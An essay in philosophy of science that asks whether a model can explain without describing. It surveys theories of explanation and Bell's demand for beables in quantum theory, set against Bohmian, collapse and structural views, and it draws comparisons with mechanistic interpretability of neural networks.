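# Explaining without describing: quantum theory and the assessment of AI interpretability explanations

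## Background: explanation, quantum models and models of neural networks

A scientific model is a simplified, usually mathematical stand-in for some part of the world. Scientists use models to predict what will happen and to explain why. Familiar models explain partly by describing something new. Newton explained the orbits of the planets with a model containing masses and gravitational forces, and people who accepted the explanation generally came to believe in masses and forces too. The question is whether a model can still explain anything if it adds no new description of its subject and nobody is quite sure where it stops applying.

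Philosophers have pursued this question furthest for quantum theory, the physics of atoms, light and matter on small scales. Physicists use the theory to explain, among other things, why ordinary matter is stable, why the periodic table has its structure and how lasers work. The philosopher Richard Healey notes in *A Pragmatist Understanding of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) that people agree about the theory's success but still argue, a century after its birth, over how to understand it. The physicist John Bell thought it could explain the world properly only once someone had restated it in terms of definite existing things, which he called "beables". Other writers look for the explanation in the theory's mathematical structure and try to stay neutral about what exists. In *How Quantum Theory Helps us Explain*, Healey denies that the theory's central mathematical object describes physical systems,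 but argues that the theory still helps us explain them.

A similar question arises about artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind language models and image classifiers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how these networks produce their outputs. They explain many different behaviours with the same kind of element, a "feature", but they do not agree on what a feature is. It is an open question whether they can learn anything from the quantum debate, since the two subjects differ in ways that may matter.

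### Describing, applying and explaining

It is easy to run together what a model's elements describe, where the model applies, and whether it explains.

A theory's descriptive resources are the terms it provides for describing a system. Kepler's laws describe the paths and timing of the planets and can be stated without mentioning mass or force. Newton's theory, which explained these laws, added both terms. An ontology is a statement of what exists according to a theory. A new term need not refer to a new thing, but Healey observes that once a term contributes to a good explanation, people have a starting point for inferring that it stands for something real.

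A model's reach is the range of cases in which someone can correctly apply it. Hooke's law states that a spring pulls back with a force proportional to its extension, *F* = −*kX*. It holds only up to a point, because a spring stretched too far will break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* contrasts this with Newton's law of gravitation, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², which holds over a far wider range of masses and distances but also fails where general relativistic effects become important. An engineer can find out by experiment where Hooke's law fails for a particular spring without having a view about what happens inside the metal.

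Explanation requires more than accurate description or reliable prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a field guide, which may describe a bird's appearance with perfect accuracy without explaining why the bird looks that way. A falling barometer gives a sailor good reason to expect a storm, but Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, points out that this does not give the sailor an understanding of why the storm occurs.

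Few people would dispute that one can describe or predict something without explaining it. It is harder to say whether one can explain something without giving a new description of it, and the answer depends partly on what an explanation is.

### What makes something an explanation

The modern debate starts with the philosopher Carl Hempel, who held that an explanation is an argument. Its premises state particular circumstances and at least one law of nature, and its conclusion states the thing to be explained. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel illustrates this with something John Dewey noticed while washing up. When Dewey took glass tumblers out of hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate, soap bubbles came out from under the rims, grew, stopped, and then went back in. The tumblers had trapped cool air, which expanded as the hot glass warmed it and pushed the soap film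 outwards. Then everything cooled and the film retreated. The bubbles' behaviour follows deductively from these circumstances and the gas laws, so the argument shows that it "was to be expected", as Hempel puts it.

For explanations that use statistical laws, Hempel required the premises to make the outcome highly probable. This requirement fits badly with real chance. If an atom has an even chance of decaying in the next hour and does decay, no true premise about its earlier state made the decay highly probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that quantum mechanics explains the probabilities and not the individual events. Healey agrees that the theory cannot explain why one outcome occurs and not another. This limitation matters less than it may seem, because physicists mostly want to explain general regularities.

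The best-known objection to Hempel concerns a flagpole. One can deduce the length of its shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and the deduction seems to explain the shadow's length. But one can also deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow using the same laws. Hempel's conditions do not distinguish this deduction from the first, although nobody thinks the shadow explains the pole's height.

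An obvious diagnosis is that the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse. Causal accounts of explanation build on this. Wesley Salmon once held that to explain an event is to trace the physical processes and interactions that led up to it, as when one follows two billiard balls to their collision. But a moving ball may carry a smear of chalk from the cue as well as momentum, and tracing its path does not show that only the momentum matters to what happens next.

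James Woodward's interventionist account deals with this more directly. Roughly, *C* causes *E* if someone could change *E*, or its probability, by intervening on *C*, where an intervention changes *C* so that any effect on *E* comes only through *C*. An explanation then has to answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. For example, a physicist who derives the strength of the electric field around a long charged wire from Coulomb's law can also work out what the field would have been had someone bent the wire into a loop. Painting the wire another colour would not change the field, so the colour has no place in the explanation. Reach matters here too, because for Woodward a generalisation can explain only if it continues to hold under at least some interventions, and one that holds under more of them can usually answer more questions. It does not have to hold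 everywhere. Hooke's law fails for an overstretched spring but can still explain the behaviour of one that nobody has overstretched.

A related group of philosophers, the "new mechanists", think of explanation as showing how organised parts produce the behaviour of a whole. They have mostly had biology in mind. Interpretability researchers and their commentators take much of their talk of mechanisms from the new mechanists.

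Friedman's unification account proposes that science gives us understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept as brute. His main example is the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a large collection of moving molecules. Physicists already had one law relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, another for how fast gases diffuse, and separate facts about how much heat they absorb. All of these follow, at least approximately, from the assumption that molecules obey the laws of mechanics, which also apply to planets and falling stones. Friedman thinks that if the theory had yielded only one of the gas laws, we would have replaced one brute fact with another. He allows the basic facts to be unfamiliar or unnatural, "even as strange as the basic facts of quantum mechanics".

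Counting facts is awkward, though, since anyone can join four laws with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman tried to block this by asking whether we could have separate grounds for accepting the parts, but his version ran into technical difficulties. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, counts patterns of derivation instead. A pattern is an argument with blanks, together with instructions for filling them and a specification of which steps follow from which. One line of a pattern might read "Organisms homozygous for *A* develop *P*", with instructions to replace *A* with the name of a gene variant and *P* with the name of a trait. For Kitcher, the best explanations belong to the system that derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning that they place real restrictions on the arguments that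 fit them. Otherwise unification would be trivial, because a sufficiently loose pattern fits any argument.

Kitcher answers the flagpole problem by noting that we already explain the dimensions of objects, including poles, by how they were formed and what has happened to them since. A second pattern that derived sizes from shadows would increase the number of patterns without yielding new conclusions, and it could not replace the existing pattern because many objects cast no useful shadow. Critics doubt that this answer works in general. In Newtonian mechanics, we can derive the planets' present positions from their future ones as economically as the reverse, but we do not ordinarily say that the future explains the present.

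### Quantum theory in brief

A quantum state is the mathematical object from which the theory's users calculate probabilities. Consider a particle that can take either of two paths through an apparatus, and write |0⟩ for the state in which it takes the upper path and |1⟩ for the lower. Then

|ψ⟩ = *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩

is also a possible state, a superposition of the two. Here *a* and *b* are numbers (complex ones, in general). The Born rule turns them into probabilities: a detector on the upper path finds the particle with probability |*a*|², and a detector on the lower path finds it with probability |*b*|². If *a* = *b* = 1/√2, each probability is 1/2.

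So far this looks like ignorance about which path the particle took, as with a coin under a cup. The difference appears when an experimenter takes the detectors away and brings the paths back together, so that the particle leaves by one of two exits. Suppose the first exit corresponds to the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. A particle that had definitely taken the upper path would leave by this exit half the time, and so would a particle that had definitely taken the lower one. If every particle took one path or the other, then, half of them should come out there. But the Born rule gives

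|(1/√2)(1/√2) + (1/√2)(1/√2)|² = 1,

and in a well-aligned experiment essentially all of them do. Physicists call this interference. The bright and dark bands of the double-slit experiment are another instance of it. Incidentally, the state in this example is a superposition of the two paths but corresponds exactly to one of the exits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Issues in Quantum Theory* warns that it is an error to speak as if some states were superpositions and others were not, since one can write any state as a superposition of others.

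Interaction with the surroundings can weaken or destroy interference. Air molecules or stray light, for example, may end up in one state when the particle takes the upper path and a different state when it takes the lower. In the simplest case, the probability of the first exit becomes ½(1 + *c*), where *c* measures how far these two states of the surroundings overlap. When the surroundings carry no trace of the path, *c* = 1 and the interference is complete. When they carry a perfect record of it, *c* = 0 and the probability falls to ½, as if the particle had taken one path or the other. This process, called decoherence, is extremely fast and practically irreversible for everyday objects. The full state of particle and surroundings still contains both alternatives, so decoherence does not select one of them.

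Much of the disagreement over quantum theory begins with measurement. When applied to a measuring device, the theory's ordinary equation of motion gives a superposition of different pointer readings, but people who look at the device see one reading. In the pilot-wave theory, particles always have definite positions, and the quantum state guides them. Collapse theories change the equation so that superpositions of large objects rapidly break down. Hugh Everett's followers keep the equation and accept that every outcome occurs, each in its own branch or "world". Healey and some others deny that the quantum state describes the device.

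These approaches share what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a common operational core, recipes for calculating the probabilities of experimental outcomes. They agree on nearly all predictions. The main exception is collapse theories, which are strictly speaking different theories and depart slightly from the standard predictions in experiments that are very hard to perform. Experiments have therefore done little to narrow the options, and Healey quotes the physicist David Mermin's complaint that new interpretations appear every day and none ever disappear.

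It is also somewhat unclear how widely quantum theory applies. In practice, physicists apply it to the system they are studying and describe the apparatus in ordinary terms, and the boundary between the two is somewhat arbitrary. Its placement rarely affects a calculation, but the arbitrariness matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know whether the theory applies to everything.

### Neural networks in brief

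An artificial neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, for instance one that replaces negative totals with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well at its task. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, while the numbers that the neurons produce, called activations, vary with the input.

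The activations of a layer with *n* neurons form a vector of *n* numbers, or a point in an *n*-dimensional "activation space". A direction in that space is a particular way of combining neurons. For example, if a layer has two neurons with activations (2, 1) on some input, the activation along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The arithmetic is the same for real layers, which may have thousands of neurons.

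Directions matter because single neurons have proved hard to interpret. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers now suspect that networks encode features as directions spread over many neurons, and that they fit in more features than there are neurons by using directions that are nearly at right angles. Researchers call this "superposition", but the idea is different from superposition in quantum theory and involves no quantum physics.

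Kowalska and Kwaśnicka formally define a feature as a direction in activation space, but Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people sometimes use "feature" for something inside the network, such as a direction, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve in an image or the Golden Gate Bridge.

In some methods, a researcher only records activations and looks for patterns in them. In others, the researcher intervenes by changing an internal activation and observing the effect on the output. Ablation removes the component of the activations along a chosen direction. For example, removing the component along the direction above from the activations (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6). Steering adds to the activations along a direction, and three more units along the one above turn (2, 1) into (3.8, 3.4). Patching replaces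 an activation with one recorded while the network processed a different input. These are interventions in something close to Woodward's sense, and they are unusually easy to carry out because a researcher can rerun the network on the same input with a single change. More elaborate tools, such as sparse autoencoders (small networks that help to find candidate features) and circuits (connected sets of components that carry out a particular behaviour), build on the same basic quantities.

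### Why researchers look above the weights

Anyone with access to a neural network can read every weight and, given enough time, reproduce every output by arithmetic. Nothing comparable is available for the disputed parts of quantum theory. The calculation would even meet something like Hempel's standard for explanation, because it shows that the output was to be expected. Yet hardly anyone regards it as a satisfying explanation of why a network behaves as it does.

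The practical reason is size, but there is also a reason of principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers about 6 × 10²³ gas molecules expanding into a larger container. Even a record of every molecule's path would not show that an enormous number of other paths would have led to the same final pressure, which is relevant to why the gas settles there. Temperature, volume and pressure capture this. Networks have a similar property. If one reorders the neurons in a layer and moves their weights along with them, the list of weights changes but the network computes exactly the same function.

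Williams and colleagues add that neurons and weights often don't correspond to any recognisable function, so researchers look for more abstract or distributed units. They also doubt that there must be one correct way to divide up a network. Just as a biologist may study an organ, a cell or a molecule depending on the question, someone who wants to control a network's outputs may need different units from someone who wants to detect deception.

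Some philosophers do not accept that higher-level explanations are better. Elliott Sober has argued that one can always add lower-level detail without making an explanation worse, and that lower-level processes produce the effects being explained. Carl Craver regards a well-known model of how nerve cells fire as only a sketch of a mechanism, because it left out how the channels in the cell membrane open and close. On views like these, a feature-level account of a network would be a placeholder for a more detailed one.

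The comparison with gases also has a limit. Physicists could measure temperature and pressure with instruments before they had the kinetic theory, so they already had a fair understanding of the higher-level quantities. Interpretability researchers have no such independent access to features, which they mostly find with the same methods they then use to explain the network.

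## Bell: an explanation must say what exists

John Bell was a particle physicist at CERN, best known for a theorem about correlations between distant particles. He accepted the predictions of quantum mechanics but objected that textbooks present it as a theory about the results of measurements, without saying what counts as a measurement or what happens when none is taking place. In *Against 'measurement'*, Bell (1990) asked why, after 62 years, physicists still had no exact formulation of any serious part of quantum mechanics.

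Bell called a theory "exact" if it was fully mathematical, with "nothing left to the discretion of the theoretical physicist" until someone needs approximations to apply it. An exact theory need not be exactly true. His model is Euclid, whose geometry is not quite true of physical space but whose axioms still make it clear what follows from what. He called a formulation "serious" if it covered a substantial part of physics and treated laboratory apparatus as made of atoms like everything else. He considered the quantum mechanics of slow-moving particles, "perhaps" with the electromagnetic field added, serious enough, and much of the later argument about his position depends on that "perhaps".

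### The shifty split

The textbook rules, which Bell takes from Paul Dirac, refer to measurement at every step. A measurement of a quantity yields one of a fixed set of values and makes the system jump into the state that corresponds to the value found. The quantum state gives the average over many measurements. Between measurements, the state changes smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation, the theory's ordinary equation of motion. Anyone who applies these rules therefore has to decide which processes are measurements. Bell asks, sarcastically, whether the wave function of the world could not jump until the first single-celled creature appeared, or until someone had a PhD.

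He calls the resulting division of the world into "system" and "apparatus" the "shifty split", because physicists can move it. Suppose a counter detects a particle and a computer records the count. One physicist may treat the particle as the quantum system and the counter as apparatus. Another, who wants to know how the counter works, may add it to the quantum system and apply the measurement rules to the computer. The two will agree on the results for all practical purposes. But neither can put everything on the quantum side, an attempt Bell compares to a snake trying to swallow itself by the tail, because the rules only concern what something outside the system registers.

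He therefore bars ten words from any fundamental formulation, though not from applications: system, apparatus, environment, microscopic, macroscopic, reversible, irreversible, observable, information and measurement. Some presuppose the split, and others have no sharp definition. He thinks "measurement" is the worst, because it also suggests that the result was already there. But an experimenter who "measures" a particle's angular momentum always gets one of a few discrete values, whichever direction she chooses to measure along. That would be very odd if she were reading off a component of a vector that already existed. Bell would prefer "experiment", which at least reminds people that the apparatus contributes to the result.

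Bell concedes that ordinary quantum mechanics is just fine "for all practical purposes" (FAPP). Physicists learn from good examples where to put the split. He still finds this insufficient, because he thinks physics aims to understand the world and experiments are a means to that end. Restricting a theory to "piddling laboratory operations" gives up that aim. Sudbery (2018) argues in *John Bell and the great enterprise* that the founders of quantum mechanics treated testing a theory, which is one step in the scientific method, as the whole purpose of having one. Bell also suspected that the vagueness might be hiding something. If every attempt at an exact formulation failed in the same way and pointed to gravity or to the observer's mind, that would be very interesting, and nobody content with FAPP would discover it.

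### Why "and" does not become "or"

Many physicists think that no such problem remains, because the theory itself explains why we see definite results. Bell's *Against 'measurement'* examines this claim mainly as Kurt Gottfried made it in a textbook. It is easiest to follow with the two-path particle from the previous section. Let an apparatus record the path, with a pointer that moves left for the upper path and right for the lower. The Schrödinger equation then produces the joint state

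|Ψ⟩ = *a*|0⟩|L⟩ + *b*|1⟩|R⟩.

Physicists can put the same information into a density matrix, a table from which they calculate the probabilities for any measurement on the particle and apparatus together. If *a* and *b* are real numbers, and a semicolon separates the rows, the table is

ρ = ( *a*²  *ab* ; *ab*  *b*² ).

The diagonal entries are the Born-rule probabilities of finding the pointer on the left or on the right. The off-diagonal entries represent interference between the two pointer positions. To detect this interference, someone would need extraordinary control over every atom in the apparatus and its surroundings, and decoherence makes that hopeless in practice. Gottfried therefore drops these entries and writes

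ρ′ = ( *a*²  0 ; 0  *b*² ),

on the grounds that nobody will ever find the error. The new table looks just like the one for a lottery in which the pointer is on the left with probability *a*² or on the right with probability *b*².

Bell agrees that nobody will ever find the error, but asks why ρ′ should mean "left *or* right". He thinks someone who was not already looking for probabilities would read it as "left *and* right", with both terms still present but no longer interfering. The arithmetic supports his doubt, because two different collections of apparatuses can give the same ρ′. If *a* = *b* = 1/√2, then ρ′ = ( ½  0 ; 0  ½ ). A collection in which half the apparatuses point left and half point right has this table. So does a collection in which half are in the state (|0⟩|L⟩ + |1⟩|R⟩)/√2 and half are in the same state with a minus sign, because their tables, ( ½  ½ ; ½  ½ ) and ( ½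  −½ ; −½  ½ ), average to ρ′. No apparatus in the second collection points definitely left or right, so ρ′ alone cannot establish that pointers have positions.

A further difficulty arises when the off-diagonal terms become small because of the surroundings. Jeremy Butterfield, in his part of Halvorson and Butterfield (2021), *John Bell on 'Subject and Object'*, uses Bernard d'Espagnat's distinction between "proper" and "improper" mixtures. A proper mixture reflects our ignorance of the definite reading that each apparatus has. An improper mixture results from ignoring the surroundings with which the apparatus is entangled. The two have the same density matrix, but in the improper case the full state still contains both readings, so there is no definite reading for us to be ignorant of.

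Bell notes that John von Neumann reasoned in the opposite direction. Von Neumann assumed that a measurement makes the state jump to one term *or* the other, and deduced that the off-diagonal entries vanish on average. But their vanishing does not imply that the state has jumped. Gottfried also calculates averages by the usual rule, which already contains the Born probabilities of what someone outside the enlarged system would find. This calculation alone only moves the split. If he adds that the pointer was on one side before anyone looked, he changes the theory and needs to supply the quantity that determines the pointer's side and a law for how that quantity behaves.

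I think this argument succeeds against its fairly narrow target. Decoherence alone does not justify replacing "and" with "or". An Everettian can accept every step of the argument, since on that view "and" is the right answer.

### What a beable is

"Beable" is Bell's name for the kind of quantity he thinks is missing. He introduced the term in 1973 in contrast to "observable", and developed it in a 1975 talk, "The Theory of Local Beables", which opens Bell, Clauser and colleagues' *An Exchange on Local Beables*. He illustrates the idea with Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Physicists take the theory's electric and magnetic fields to be real, while its potentials are a mathematical convenience. Many different potentials describe the same physical situation, and in one common way of writing the theory a potential spreads infinitely fast. Nobody minds, because nobody thinks the potential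 exists. Similarly, Bell says, the sudden collapse of the wave function across all of space need not worry anyone who denies that the wave function is a beable, but anyone who denies this has to say what the beables are.

Without them, Bell thinks, one cannot even ask some causal questions properly. He calls a theory locally causal if, once we have specified all the beables in the shared past of two distant regions, learning what happened in one region does not change the probabilities for the other beyond what that region's own past already fixes. Imagine a radioactive nucleus that can emit a single particle, with counters all around it. Each counter has some chance of firing. If a distant counter fires, the chance for the others drops to zero, though no signal has had time to reach them. So ordinary quantum mechanics, with the beables it recognises, is not locally causal. One might hope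 that additional beables would repair this, as a hidden decision about the particle's direction would in this example. Bell proved that for certain pairs of photons no additional beables could do so. (He assumed that experimenters can choose their instrument settings freely.)

Laudisa (2024) argues in *The Evolution of the Bell Notion of Beable* that Bell's notion changed over these years. At first, beables were large-scale things like the settings of switches and knobs and the readings of instruments. Bell cited Niels Bohr, who had insisted that physicists describe their evidence in classical terms. Laudisa points out that this version could not serve Bell's purpose, because a theory whose beables are pieces of laboratory equipment still needs someone to say where the equipment begins. Soon after the opening of the 1975 talk, and more clearly in a 1984 paper, beables became whatever a theory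 posits as existing independently of observation, and Bell held that observers must consist of them too. This later version helped inspire the "primitive ontology" approach, in which a physicist first states what matter consists of and then gives the laws by which it moves.

In Bell's mature notion, beables are relative to a theory, so calling something a beable is a proposal that may turn out to be wrong. Beables also may not be enough for an explanation. Laudisa reports the philosopher Valia Allori's view that a good primitive ontology must also support explanations of how large objects behave and preserve the symmetries of the laws, and that some local beables would not meet these requirements.

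### Two theories that satisfied Bell

Bell thought that at least two existing theories removed the shifty split. The older one is the pilot-wave theory, which Louis de Broglie presented in 1927 and David Bohm revived in 1952. Its beables include the particles' positions, and the quantum state that guides the particles never collapses. If we write the wave function as ψ = *R*e^(*iS*/ħ), where *R* is its size, *S*/ħ its phase and ħ Planck's constant divided by 2π, then a particle of mass *m* moves with velocity

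*v* = (1/*m*)∇*S*,

so its speed and direction depend on how steeply *S* changes at the place where the particle is. Oldofredi (2026), in *Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, recounts that de Broglie could not fully answer an objection about a photon recoiling from a mirror, because he had left the mirror out of the quantum description. Bohm put the apparatus in. Pointers consist of particles, so they have positions, and experiments have results.

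In this theory the two-slit experiment goes as follows. Each electron passes through one slit, while its wave passes through both. Beyond the slits the wave is the sum ψ₁ + ψ₂, and the electron's velocity depends on the phase of this sum, including the part that came through the other slit. Electrons therefore follow curved paths. To see where they end up, consider a large number of electrons whose starting positions are spread out in proportion to |ψ|². Valentini (2024), in *De Broglie-Bohm Quantum Mechanics*, shows that the density of such a crowd and the quantity |ψ|² obey the same equation, so if they match at the start they match for ever. At the screen, the electrons are dense where

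|ψ₁ + ψ₂|² = |ψ₁|² + |ψ₂|² + 2Re(ψ₁\*ψ₂)

is large and sparse where the last term makes it small. These are the bright and dark bands.

The account also covers what would have happened under other arrangements, as Woodward requires of an explanation. Closing the lower slit removes ψ₂ and changes the phase everywhere beyond the barrier, so even the electrons that use the upper slit move differently. If both slits stay open but a detector records the path, the joint wave splits into two parts with different pointer positions. The actual pointer is in only one of them, and only that part guides the electron, so the bands vanish. With identical slits and a symmetric wave, the velocity across the midline is zero, so no electron can cross it. An electron that lands in the upper half of the screen must therefore have come through the upper slit.

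Bohmian mechanics even explains why a particular electron landed where it did, by where it started, which standard quantum theory does not attempt. This doesn't improve predictions, because as long as the starting positions follow |ψ|², nobody can know them more precisely than the usual uncertainty allows. The pattern also depends on that starting distribution. Some Bohmians derive the distribution by applying the Born rule to the beginning of the universe, which Valentini considers circular. He thinks that earlier distributions settled into this one much as a gas settles into equilibrium, and cites simulations in which the difference from |ψ|² decays roughly exponentially.

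Positions have a special status here. In Valentini's example, a particle guided by two equal waves travelling in opposite directions is at rest, but a so-called momentum measurement sets it moving and yields +*p* or −*p*. The particle did not have that momentum beforehand, and Bell disliked the word "measurement" because it suggests otherwise.

The other theory, which Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber (GRW) published in 1986, has only the wave function and changes its equation of motion. Occasionally and at random, a particle's wave function localises, or shrinks to a small region. This happens so rarely that it makes almost no difference to a single electron on its way through two slits. A pointer is different because it has so many particles. Suppose, for illustration, that each particle localised once every hundred million years on average. Among 6 × 10²³ particles, one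 would localise about every five billionths of a second. If the pointer is in a superposition of left and right, the particles are all left in one term and all right in the other, so localising one of them localises the whole pointer. A stated physical process therefore turns "and" into "or", at a rate the theory specifies, without anyone having to decide that a measurement has occurred.

### Whether the split belongs to the theory or to its user

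Hans Halvorson thinks that Bell's complaint rests on a misunderstanding. In Halvorson and Butterfield's exchange, he agrees that quantum mechanics needs a distinction between subject and object, but denies that it describes a world containing two kinds of thing. "Electron" is a term within the theory, whereas "subject" refers to whoever is using the theory, and no theory in physics specifies who will use it or when. If leaving choices to users is a fault, Bohmian mechanics, which Bell favoured, has it too, because its users decide how many particles to include, which forces act and when an interaction begins.

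Butterfield replies that this kind of discretion is innocuous. In classical physics, one can extend the description to the measuring device, and then to the brain of the person reading it, and the reading is still definite. In quantum mechanics, the extended description has the pointer in a superposition. Bell was complaining about that obstacle, and could accept that theories need users. Halvorson asks in return how to tell which discretion is innocuous. On his reading of Bohr, a user has to choose a classical context, such as whether to ask about position or momentum, before the theory gives any description. He considers this choice innocuous, and thinks the real lesson is that observers entangled with the world cannot describe it from outside.

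One way to separate the cases is to ask what happens when two users choose differently. Two Bohmians who include different numbers of particles may get different answers, but a larger calculation within the theory will show whose approximation was better. Two physicists who place the split differently may disagree about whether the counter had a definite reading before the computer recorded it, and the textbook rules provide no larger calculation that would settle the matter. This seems to me a real difference, and it favours Butterfield. Halvorson could still respond that the question about the counter has no answer until someone specifies a context. In that case he and Bell disagree about what a physical description ought to provide, and Bell has not shown that quantum mechanics is defective by a standard both accept. (Healey, in *Reply To: Why Bohmian theory?*, also denies that the theory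 needs a line between microscopic and macroscopic.)

### How much the precise theories can explain

Bell ended his 1990 article by asking whether either the Bohmian or the collapse theory could be made consistent with special relativity. The philosopher David Wallace, who defends Everett's interpretation, thinks the shortfall is much larger. In *The sky is blue, and other reasons quantum mechanics is not underdetermined* (2022), he argues that Bohmian and collapse theories can so far reproduce at most a small fraction of quantum theory's predictions, even for ordinary tabletop experiments.

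The sky is blue because air molecules scatter blue light more strongly than red. A classical model that treats the molecules as perfectly reflecting spheres gives a good qualitative account, but calculating exactly how blue the sky is requires a quantum theory of light. The established Bohmian and GRW theories deal with slow-moving particles and contain no such theory. The colours that atoms emit pose the same problem. Physicists can calculate an atom's energy levels without a quantum theory of light, but they measure those levels by observing the light.

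The two-slit experiment is more awkward, since it is the Bohmians' favourite example. When an electron hits a phosphor screen, it produces a flash of photons. A Bohmian cannot dismiss this as a detail of the equipment, because the theory applies the Born rule only to positions, so its defenders need to follow the process all the way to a visible record. Bell also insisted that apparatus is not a black box. By this standard, Wallace finds that the theory cannot account for any of the eight experiments in Tim Maudlin's introduction to quantum theory, because Maudlin has all of them end at a phosphor screen. It can probably account for the original Stern–Gerlach experiment, which deposited silver atoms on a sheet until there were enough to see with the naked eye. The Bohmian account of the two-slit bands remains a good explanation of why electrons arrive where they do, but it does not yet cover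 the whole experiment.

Wallace explains why it is hard to add the light. In the mechanics of slow particles, position is part of the exact basic description, and averaging it over many particles gives the positions of pointers. Quantum field theory, which covers light and fast particles, has no known quantity that serves both purposes. The mass and charge of an electron vary with the energy at which one studies it. The list of particles changes too, with physicists using quarks and gluons at high energies and protons, neutrons and mesons at lower ones. Most physicists now regard these theories as "effective", meaning they are reliable above some very small distance and leave open what happens below it. Bell's programme requires an exact statement of what exists at the most basic level, but these theories succeed without providing one.

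Bohmians have several answers. Jean Bricmont claims that Bohmian models already recover the predictions of field theory. Wallace proposes testing this by calculating one real prediction, such as how electrons scatter off positrons, from the Bohmian laws and following it through to the record. He knew of no theory that had passed this test. Detlef Dürr and Dustin Lazarovici reply that field theory is itself too badly defined for anyone to demand a Bohmian version. Wallace thinks this objection ignores fifty years of work on effective theories.

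Bell made a start on the problem in 1984 with a theory whose beables are the numbers of fermions (the class of particles that includes electrons and quarks) at each point of a spatial lattice. Sudbery notes that these numbers change by random jumps, and that the theory preserves the Born rule but is not relativistic. In *Individuality and the account of non-locality*, Esfeld (2017) argues that permanent point particles are the best ontology for field theory as well as for ordinary quantum mechanics. Valentini's overview extends the pilot-wave approach to electromagnetism and to the forces inside the nucleus. But a law of motion for the fields is only the first part of what Wallace asks for. *How a Space-Time Singularity Helps Remove the Ultraviolet Divergence Problem* (2024) develops a Bohmian process in which particles appear and disappear, and presents it as "a further step towards" a convincing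 field theory, which suggests that some Bohmians also regard the task as unfinished.

*Quantum statistical mechanics from a Bohmian perspective* (2023) defends a more modest aim. It says that Bohmian mechanics gives *a* right ontology, meaning a useful picture for a large class of phenomena, and that every theory we have is limited in this way. This position is sensible, but it gives up much of what Bell wanted, because a physicist would again need judgement to know where the picture stops applying.

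Craig Callender sees the dispute as partly about values, with Everettians caring most about how much a theory covers and Bohmians about how well it explains. Wallace replies that we can't trade agreement with the evidence for other virtues. Newtonian gravity is simpler than general relativity and agrees with it for slow bodies and weak fields, but nobody concludes that the choice between them is a matter of taste. I think he is right about the role of evidence, but that doesn't make Bohmian explanations worthless where they work, just as it doesn't make Newtonian ones worthless.

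Bell's favoured theories seem to show that a clear ontology does not guarantee wide reach, but they do not show that it prevents it. Newton's theory had both to a considerable degree, and Everettians would say that theirs does too, with the quantum state as what exists. The more specific problem with the Bohmian and GRW theories is that they rely on a quantity that is basic in one part of physics but apparently not in the rest.

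Wallace also doubts that the particles Bohmians add always help explain the phenomena, even where the theory does apply. Bohmians list superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, among their successes. But the standard explanation uses only the quantum state, and Wallace observes that a Bohmian who gives it can ignore the particles until the very end.

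## The structural view: the mathematics of the model explains

Wallace's point about superconductivity suggests that Bohmians and Everettians can give much the same explanation while disagreeing about what exists. Some philosophers have generalised from cases like this, holding that the mathematics of quantum theory can explain a phenomenon whichever interpretation is right.

In *Scientific Explanation in Quantum Theory*, the philosopher of physics Robert Clifton describes how he came to the structural view. In his early work he took intuitive ideas about what the quantum world might be like, made them precise, and checked whether they fitted the theory's mathematical structure. He began to wonder why anyone who trusted that structure to rule ideas out would not also trust it to explain.

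### What counts as a structural explanation

Clifton takes his definition of structural explanation, with small changes, from R. I. G. Hughes. On this definition, someone explains a feature *B* of the world by displaying a mathematical model of part of the world and demonstrating that the model has a feature *A* that corresponds to *B* and "is not explicit in the definition of the model". Structural explanations may mention causes, but they don't have to.

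The standard example comes from special relativity. An observer who moves past a metre stick, along its length, at 60% of the speed of light finds that it is only 80 centimetres long. In the theory's geometry, the stick's history is a strip in spacetime, and to measure its length is to cut across the strip along a line of simultaneous events. Observers in relative motion disagree about which events are simultaneous, so they cut at different angles. The length of a cut is

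√(Δ*x*² − *c*²Δ*t*²),

where Δ*x* and Δ*t* are the distance and time between its ends for someone at rest relative to the stick. That person's own cut has Δ*x* = 1 and Δ*t* = 0, which gives 1 metre. The moving observer's cut has Δ*x* = 1 and *c*Δ*t* = 0.6, which gives √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. Nothing squeezes the stick. Clifton notes that some philosophers still regard the geometry as a convenient summary of causal facts, such as facts about the signals that observers use to judge simultaneity.

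The condition that *A* must not be explicit excludes models that merely list what they are supposed to explain. One example is a table of the colours hydrogen emits, which contains each colour only because somebody entered it. A model that consists of an electron, a proton and the Schrödinger equation contains no such list, so a physicist has to derive the colours from it. Clifton expects this condition to achieve some of what Friedman and Kitcher wanted unification to achieve. Felline (2008), in *Structural Explanation*, doubts that he can rely on Kitcher here, because Kitcher's account has its own trouble with spurious unification. She thinks understanding comes from seeing what role *A* plays in the model and how it depends on the rest.

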